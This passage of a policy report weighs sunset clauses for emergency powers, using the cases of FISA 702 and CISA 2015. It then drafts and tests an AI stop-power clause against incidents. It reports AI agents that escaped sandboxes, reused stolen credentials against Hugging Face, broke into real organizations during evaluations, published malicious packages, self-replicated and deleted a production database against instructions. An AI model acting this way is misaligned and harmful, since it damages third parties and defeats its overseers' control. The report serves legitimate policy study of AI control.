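The two short periods do not limit an emergency's total length. A president could keep a grid order in force for a year by issuing 25 findings. But he would have to state each time that the facts still justified the order, and a court could later compare those statements with the evidence. Under the 2001 authorization, by contrast, presidents added new enemies for years without having to ask Congress for a renewal.

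### How national emergencies have ended

Congress chose yearly expiry because old emergencies had remained in effect after their causes had passed. In 1973 a Senate committee found four still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. The 1976 Act ended those four.

There are now many more than four. The Federation of American Scientists' *Eye on Emergencies* (2021) counted 38 in February 2021. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* follows each declaration up to June 24, 2026. Its first 89 entries divide as follows:

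| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| A president renewed it and nobody has ended it | 44 |
| A president ended it | 32 |
| It expired, or apparently nobody renewed or ended it | 5 |
| Congress ended it | 1 |
| The list records no renewal or ending | 7 |

Of the 38 emergencies that are over, only five seem to have ended because nobody renewed them. One of these concerned Russian uranium, and the president had already declared a replacement that protected the same property. Another was the 2009 swine flu emergency, where yearly expiry usefully removed a declaration that nobody needed any longer. Congress ended only one of the 38, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023.

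Renewal can become a formality. On March 24, 2026, President Trump renewed four emergencies, over South Sudan, cyberattacks, Russia and the trade deficit. A month earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that the tariffs he imposed under the trade emergency were unlawful. In May he renewed an emergency over property belonging to Iraq, even though none of its original substantive provisions have been in effect since 2014.

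A president can also let an emergency lapse by mistake. An emergency over Iran's oil industry technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the previous renewal had come two months early and the next one was not moved up to match. A drafter can avoid this by writing a calendar date for expiry into the statute instead of counting a year from the last signature.

### Section 215 of the Patriot Act

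Renewal by Congress has a more mixed record. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let the FBI obtain business records and other items for terrorism and espionage investigations. Congress set it to expire at the end of 2005, then extended it several times. From 2006 the National Security Agency relied on it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The program was still secret when Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011, so the public could not debate its most important use.

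Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, revealed the program in 2013. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that section 215 did not authorize the program. The section was due to expire weeks later, so supporters could no longer keep it simply by blocking reform. It lapsed on June 1, and the next day the USA FREEDOM Act renewed it but banned bulk collection.

The section lapsed again in March 2020. The House and Senate passed different renewals, President Trump threatened a veto, and neither version became law. Investigators could still use the section for investigations that had begun before the lapse. For new ones, they went back to an earlier law that covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental companies.

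The 2015 reform is good evidence that a deadline can improve a law. The 2010 and 2011 deadlines brought no such improvement, because most people did not know what there was to reform. A sunset on a stop power should therefore come with a public report on how officials have used the power.

### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the program covers hundreds of thousands of people a year and contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to the government.

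Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was due to expire on April 20, 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and Congress passed short extensions to April 30 and then June 12. Its supporters could not agree on a longer extension. On April 29 the House voted 235–191 to renew it until 2029, but attached a ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency. A Senate vote to take up the bill failed 47–52 on June 5, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

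By then the dispute also involved President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* reported that Democrats had opposed an extension since that choice. The House failed to pass one on June 11, and section 702 lapsed the next night for the first time since 2008. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted the lapse.

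Surveillance under FISA Section 702 continued after the section's repeal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), orders and directives already in force continue until their own expiry dates, as does the legal protection for companies that obey them. A court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March 2026, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, the government will generally need an individual order for each target.

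This arrangement has survived a legal challenge. According to the Brennan Center, Yahoo refused to obey an existing directive in 2008, during a gap between section 702 and the law before it, and the surveillance court ruled that the directive was still valid. Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* notes that the government has taken advantage of the rule by seeking to renew its directives shortly before the statute expired.

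Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal because companies might begin to refuse to cooperate. He was asking for the power back, so he had little reason to play down the harm.

The continuing orders also reduced the pressure on Congress, which had still not renewed section 702 by late November. Senator Mark Warner thought renewal could pass that year only as part of a larger bill. More than two dozen advocacy groups objected, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, arguing that legislators should debate reforms openly instead of slipping an extension into a must-pass bill. If Warner is right, Congress might extend section 702 in a few lines of the defense bill, with little of the review that the sunset was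 supposed to force.

The lapse also made a substitute more attractive. On June 6 two Senate committee chairs urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft, "if necessary", an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. A government that lost its power to stop AI systems might similarly return to export controls.

### The information-sharing law of 2015

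The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share information about computer threats. Congress gave it a ten-year life so that legislators could revisit and revise it, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. It has since lapsed twice:

| Dates | Status |
|---|---|
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
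| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | First extension |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | Second extension |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | Third extension |

The federal law on sharing cyber threat information has lapsed twice, for a total of about a tenth of the time since its original sunset, based on the dates in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A ten-year renewal has wide support, including from the White House. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it because he wants to add a ban on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

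At the start of December 2026, the cyber sharing law was due to expire on December 11. The House's defense bill would extend it through 2035, but the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version in a 50–46 vote in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

The lapses seem to have done little immediate harm. A month into the first one, a senior federal cybersecurity official said that sharing was "holding steady", though he expected harder conversations with companies later, according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing 'holding steady' despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). Congress covered the gap by making the February renewal retroactive to the original expiry date, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains.

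But other programs can come to depend on a temporary law. In July industry groups warned that a lapse in the cyber information-sharing law would endanger Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Authority to act against a rogue AI would have a similar weakness, because officials often depend on victims for evidence. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), published a month before the existing protections were due to end, reports that President Trump's AI task force met on November 12 and discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. An AI statute should include its own protection for people who report a rogue system, and that protection should not expire.

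### Whether a sunset is worth the risk

The main reason for a sunset is to force a review. A stop power would be new, and Congress cannot know in advance how officials will use it. Without an end date, a legislator who discovered abuses would have to assemble enough votes to override a veto, whereas a sunset makes the government justify the power in order to keep it. Section 215 shows that this can work, but only once legislators have the facts and are willing to let the power lapse.

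The information-sharing law is strong evidence against supporters' further expectation that sunsets will keep definitions current, which matters in a field where a model may be obsolete in a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) notes that the law does not specifically address artificial intelligence. Yet the February renewal changed only the expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*. A new date is the easiest thing for legislators to agree on when they are about to miss a deadline. The House bill would add a definition of AI, so that update is held up by the same dispute as the renewal.

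The most serious objection is that anyone can know in advance when the power will lapse. If officials need the stop power once every two years on average, a six-week lapse has about a 6% chance of including such an incident, and a three-day lapse about 0.4%. But these figures assume that incidents happen at random, and a criminal who planned to release an agent could read the expiry date in the statute and wait for it.

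The mild effects of the recent lapses are not very reassuring either. Companies can go on sharing information without a statute, and one yearly approval under section 702 covers a vast number of targets. A shutdown order, by contrast, covers only one system, so if the power lapsed, an official could do nothing about the next one. Renewing the power retroactively could not undo damage a system had already done.

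A sunset still seems worthwhile for a power that could switch off a company's main product. But the drafter should not rely on it to update definitions, and should avoid a design in which an unrelated dispute could make the whole power lapse all at once.

### A schedule with three clocks

The periods below are estimates, since nobody has experience of such a law.

| What expires | Period | Who can renew it | If nobody acts | What the clock protects against |
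|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order | 72 hours, extendable to 15 days in total | A more senior official, then only a court | The stop ends | A mistaken stop that continues because nobody has looked at it again |
| Definitions added by rule | Two years | The Secretary, after a published review | The statute's own wording applies | Outdated lists and thresholds |
| The power to issue orders | Four years | Congress | A weaker power for 90 days, then none | Misuse, and a power that has outlived its purpose |

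The time limit on an order has to allow for how long a real shutdown takes. Suppose an official had ordered OpenAI on July 20, 2026 to stop the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack, along with its derivatives. The initial 72-hour period would have expired on July 23, two days before OpenAI finished stopping all training and inference for those models. Extending the order to 15 days would have kept it in force until August 4, long enough to cover the further version that OpenAI shut down on July 29.

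Before extending an order, the senior official should hear from the company and state in writing why the danger continues. When an order ends, the company may restart its system. Officials should not be able to issue a second order without new evidence, such as the system stealing another password.

The four acts in the conduct test should stay in the statute and last as long as the power does. Only the Secretary's additions would expire separately, after two years unless renewed. If the Secretary added a fifth act in March 2028 and didn't renew it, it would drop out in March 2030 and the original four would remain. The same rule could cover changes to the size threshold for companies that must maintain an off switch. If the government forgot to renew an addition, it would lose some coverage but not the whole trigger.

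An expiry date for additions is also better than a bare duty to update them, because agencies miss deadlines. A federal rule on reporting cyber incidents was due in October 2025, according to Bureaucracy Times, and was still under review at the White House in November 2026. If the Secretary missed the yearly update required by the AI Kill Switch Act, the old definition would apparently stay in force.

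The power itself should expire well away from both the end of the government's financial year and a congressional election. The information-sharing law was due to expire on September 30, the last day of the financial year, so it lapsed along with government funding during a budget dispute. May 31 of an odd-numbered year would be better. Nine months before that date, the government should publish every order it has issued, the evidence for each, how many proved mistaken and what they cost.

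If Congress then failed to vote, officials would keep a reduced power for 90 days. They could still order a company to stop a system for 72 hours, but only a court could extend the order, and officials could not take direct action. Existing orders would stay in force until they expire, and companies would keep their rights to appeal and compensation. The duty to maintain an off switch should be permanent, since a company that had dismantled one could need months to rebuild it. The 90 days should not be renewable, because the nine months of surveillance left under section 702 made it easy for Congress to put off a vote on renewal.

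## A sample clause tested on eight cases

An official facing an attack needs the definitions, standard of proof and time limits in one text she can read in a few minutes. The clause below is an illustration written for this report and is not taken from any bill.

### The narrow clause

> **1. Target.** This section applies to software in which a trained model chooses the actions. It also applies to that software's copies, to the accounts and programs through which it acts, and to other software that takes over access it has stolen.
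>
> **2. Conduct.** An official may act if, within the past seven days, including during a test, the software has:
>
> (a) kept running after a person entitled to stop it sent a valid stop instruction and the time registered for a safe shutdown passed;
>
> (b) copied itself or its model to a computer whose owner had not agreed;
>
> (c) used a credential that nobody entitled to issue it had given it;
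>
> (d) disabled a monitoring or shutdown mechanism without authorization, or falsified records on which such a mechanism relies; or
>
> (e) damaged data or a computer without authorization;
>
> and the software is likely to cause substantial harm to people or computers outside its operator's control before the operator stops it.
>
> **3. Proof.** The official must reasonably believe, from specific facts she has written down before acting, that this conduct occurred and that this software is responsible. Reasonable suspicion is enough for measure (i). Measure (iv) requires probable cause.
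>
> **4. Official.** A duty officer whom the Director of CISA has named in writing may use measures (i) to (iii). Only the Director may approve measure (iv).
>
> **5. Measures.** The official must choose the mildest measure likely to prevent the harm: (i) require a company to preserve and search its records; (ii) suspend an account or credential; (iii) pause the software; (iv) disconnect the machines it runs on. She must order the developer, operator or host to carry out the measure, and may do so herself only if none of them can or will act in time. She may not delete data.
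>
> **6. Duration.** A measure ends after 72 hours. A more senior official may extend it to a total of 15 days, and only a court may extend it further.

The target includes an agent whose model runs on another company's servers, but not a worm that follows a fixed list of steps. An official can sometimes tell the two apart from outside. For example, Hugging Face recognized an autonomous agent system from its own logs before it knew which model was involved. The wording on stolen access would have covered the OpenAI agents that used leftover key material on July 19. A reference to any software "using the same credentials" would have been too broad, because the victim's own programs also use the stolen credentials.

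Conditions (a) to (e) are the conduct test and the damage test. The clause has no exception for testing, but ordinary tests don't trigger it because the likely harm must fall on somebody outside the operator's control. The seven-day period lets an official act after a victim has contained a break-in, when the agents may still be running elsewhere.

The harm condition adapts the test from mining law, which would depend on whether the operator *could* end the conduct in time. OpenAI could have halted its agents on any day in July, so that wording might have excluded the Hugging Face attack even while OpenAI knew nothing about it. The clause therefore covers harm that is likely to happen before the operator actually stops the software.

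Paragraph 3 treats what happened and what was responsible as separate questions, since an official may be sure of one and not the other. A named duty officer can act on a weekend but cannot disconnect a data center on her own authority. More damaging measures require more proof, in line with the K/L rule. The clause does not authorize deletion, because that would destroy evidence. The 72-hour period is the first of the three clocks, and the other two belong elsewhere in the statute.

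### A broader version

The second version keeps paragraphs 3 to 6 and replaces the first two:

> This section applies to any automated system. An official may act if the system is operating outside effective human control or seriously endangers the public.

The table shows how both versions and H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, apply to eight cases. "Covered" means that an official who knew the facts could use the text to act against the system itself. The foreign state is assumed to run its own model.

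| Case | Narrow clause | Words that decide it | Broad version | H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face swarm | Covered | "used a credential" | Covered | Unclear |
| Copied weights on rented servers, with no human operator | Unclear | "had not agreed" | Covered | Not covered |
| The same weights run by criminals who break into businesses | Covered | "used a credential" | Covered | Not covered |
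| A coding agent that deletes a customer's data against instructions | Not covered | "before the operator stops it" | Unclear | Unclear |
| A conventional worm | Not covered | "a trained model" | Covered | Not covered |
| A licensed security-testing agent that strays out of scope | Unclear | "credential" | Covered | Not covered |
| A foreign state's agent in a utility, using a stolen password | Covered | "nobody entitled to issue it" | Covered | Not covered |
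| A lawful agent whose owner has vanished | Not covered | The five listed acts | Covered | Not covered |

H.R. 9917 clearly covers none of the eight cases, mostly because its orders bind only large companies that sell access to their models. The list is a little unfair to the bill because it omits the case the bill handles best, in which a commercial model sabotages its owner's shutdown instruction.

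The narrow clause gives the result most people would probably want in six of the eight cases. The broad version applies to seven, including the harmless translation agent. Anyone who already has the eight cases can draft a clause to fit them, so incidents that happen later would be a better test.

### The Hugging Face swarm

OpenAI's agents were using other people's credentials two months before the break-in. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on May 13 used a Hugging Face token exposed online to look for a missing protein file. On May 26, other agents used exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and a program there that could relay web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack. Around the same time, one of its teams noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules.

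If condition (c) were enough on its own, an official could have paused OpenAI's training run because an agent had searched for a protein file. The requirement of likely harm prevents this. The agents probably met that requirement by July 9, two days before they first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. By then they had taken control of the machine hosting their sandbox, reached the internet and begun using a stranger's account on a storage service as a base.

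The word "likely" also matters. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) relays an account in which the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, apparently connected with the tests. If the clause required proof of substantial harm already done, OpenAI could have argued that there was none. Because the clause requires only likely harm, officials will sometimes stop agents that would have done little damage.

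Under H.R. 9917, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the result could depend on which model an official names. The model that led the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, and one ran code on a Hugging Face production machine. If the bill counts each model's revenue separately, the Secretary might have power over the commercial model but not over the prototype that did most of the damage. Removing "from such technology" from the revenue test would solve this, but then any company with $500 million in sales of anything, such as a supermarket chain, could be covered if it met the bill's other conditions.

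The agents' purpose is also open to argument. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. The narrow clause works whichever description is right, because the agents did use the credentials.

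### The unattended copy

Suppose a copy of a commercial model runs on rented servers, earns enough to pay for them and takes instructions from nobody. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes agents that people deliberately release to spread from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. That distinction matters to a prosecutor, but condition (b) applies equally to both, because the official may know only that a model is running where nobody expected it.

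The outcome in this case depends on the word "agreed". The host agreed to rent out a server but probably did not know what would run on it. If the copy used a stolen payment account, condition (c) applies. If it paid with money it had earned, the host's agreement may be enough to keep the copy outside the clause.

A drafter could add that agreement given to a customer who uses a false name does not count. The clause would then cover most unattended copies, since a model has no legal name, but also an agent that a journalist runs under a pseudonym. It would still apply to the journalist's agent only if the agent seemed likely to cause substantial harm, so the danger to her is modest. The bigger drawback is that the change would give officials a reason to examine anonymous customers.

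It may be better to keep the wording and have the official tell the host what is on its servers. A responsible host would switch the servers off. If the copy kept running after the host's instruction, condition (a) would apply, and if it moved to a computer whose owner had not agreed, condition (b) would. The weakness of this approach is that a host might keep the servers on to collect the rent, and the official could not compel it to act until the copy committed one of the listed acts.

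Asking the host also works best while few hosts can run such a system. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that the most capable models may need specialized infrastructure and much more hardware, but warns that containment will become much harder once self-replication works on cheap machines. Congress should therefore not assume that asking a few hosts will always be enough.

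*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines "without human supervision". The replica includes the model's weights, its application code and the environment it runs in. If a drafter used this technical definition, an official would struggle to prove that no human was supervising the agent. The word "complete" would also exclude an agent that copied only its own program and kept using a model hosted elsewhere.

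H.R. 9917 would not help, because its order would go to the developer, who cannot switch off someone else's servers. The broad version's phrase "outside effective human control" covers the copy at once, but it also covers the translation agent whose owner vanished.

### The coding agent

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the programming tool Cursor. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that also affected PocketOS's customers. The agent had permission to work on a routine task but not to delete the database. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive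 commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them.

The deletion meets condition (e), damage without authorization. But it took nine seconds, and nothing suggests that the agent would have gone on to harm anyone else before PocketOS stopped it. The official therefore has no authority to act, because of the words "before the operator stops it".

Without those words, she could pause the agent for 72 hours, more than twice as long as the outage. PocketOS would gain nothing and would lose one of its tools while trying to recover. Such mistakes also seem common enough to take up much of an agency's time. Nolan (2025) reported that an agent made by Replit, another coding company, deleted a live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes.

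Better engineering would help more than a stop order. Tom's Hardware reports that the cloud provider's interface wiped the backups along with the main database, so a delay before deleting backups would have contained much of the damage. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* says that PocketOS eventually recovered the data. Both accounts rely heavily on the founder's online posts.

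The clause would apply, however, if a bad update made the same agent delete one company's database after another all afternoon, because more harm would be likely before the operator stopped it.

H.R. 9917 covers a system that disobeys instructions in a "high-stakes context", so the coding agent's case depends on whether a car rental database counts as one. It probably doesn't, though a company that lost every reservation might argue that it does. Deleting the phrase would make almost any disobedient agent a possible emergency, while replacing it with a list of industries would miss important databases in unlisted industries.

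### The straying tester

Two sets of incidents show how a legitimate tester can end up attacking strangers. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models broke into the systems of three real organizations while looking for a hidden piece of text. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

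Whether the narrow clause applies depends on how the model gained access. Anthropic's models exploited both weak passwords and web addresses that required no login. Guessing a password meets condition (c), but opening an address that requires no login does not. In the incident Anthropic considers most serious, a model extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Condition (c) would not apply if the model reached the database without using any of those credentials.

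Replacing "used a credential" with "got past a technical barrier" would extend the clause to more break-ins, including those that exploit a software flaw. It would also cover an agent that evades a website's limit on requests, which is seldom an emergency. The harm condition would exclude most such cases, so the change seems worth making. Opening an unprotected web address would remain outside the clause, because search engines do this routinely.

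A clause based on what the tester permitted would be harder to apply. In July 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one security challenge 122 times, deliberately giving the agents internet access, and found that they took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the runs. OpenAI (2026) explains that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not cover how they could use the open internet. An official would have to interpret those instructions to decide whether an agent had exceeded them. It would be easier to ask the computer's owner whether it had agreed to the test.

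GPT-5.6 Sol would meet condition (c) through one action, reusing a token for the software site GitHub that another laboratory's agent had left exposed. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this was likely to cause substantial harm. UK AISI also contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, so a phone call would probably have been enough.

The clause has to cover the programs through which an agent acts, because stopping the model is not always enough. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. In about an hour, 15 systems belonging to other people downloaded and ran it. Pausing the model would have left the package online. An order to the registry could have got it removed, though the registry's own security systems removed it first.

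H.R. 9917 would probably not cover these tests even without its exclusion for structured testing. The bill's loss-of-control standard requires an unintended goal, and Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Replacing that standard with one based on conduct would cover such cases, but the Secretary could then no longer act on a hidden goal before the system did something forbidden.

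### Errors that no wording removes

An official cannot apply any clause to an attack that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but the company did not find them until late July. When it published its account, it had reached two victims, and neither had noticed the break-ins on its own.

She may also blame the wrong party. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, it did not know whose agents were responsible. Schneier suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. A false accusation during the four days before OpenAI came forward could have caused one. Paragraph 3 reduces this risk by requiring facts about the system responsible, but that system may keep operating while she looks for them.

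The facts available to an official may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". Hugging Face first tried commercial models for its investigation, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. An official who had not prepared such a model in advance could lose hours to the same problem.

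Any standard of proof short of certainty will also permit some wrongful pauses. If officials who reasonably believe they have found a rogue system are right four times in five, 20 pauses will include about four mistakes. Requiring more proof would prevent some of those mistakes, but officials would then miss some real threats. Some harm will always happen too fast for a person to decide whether to act, as the nine-second deletion did.

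Finally, the clause lets officials keep a system offline for 15 days without a court's approval, which may not be long enough to learn why it misbehaved. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months. After the 15 days, officials might have to persuade a court to extend the shutdown before anyone could explain what had gone wrong.
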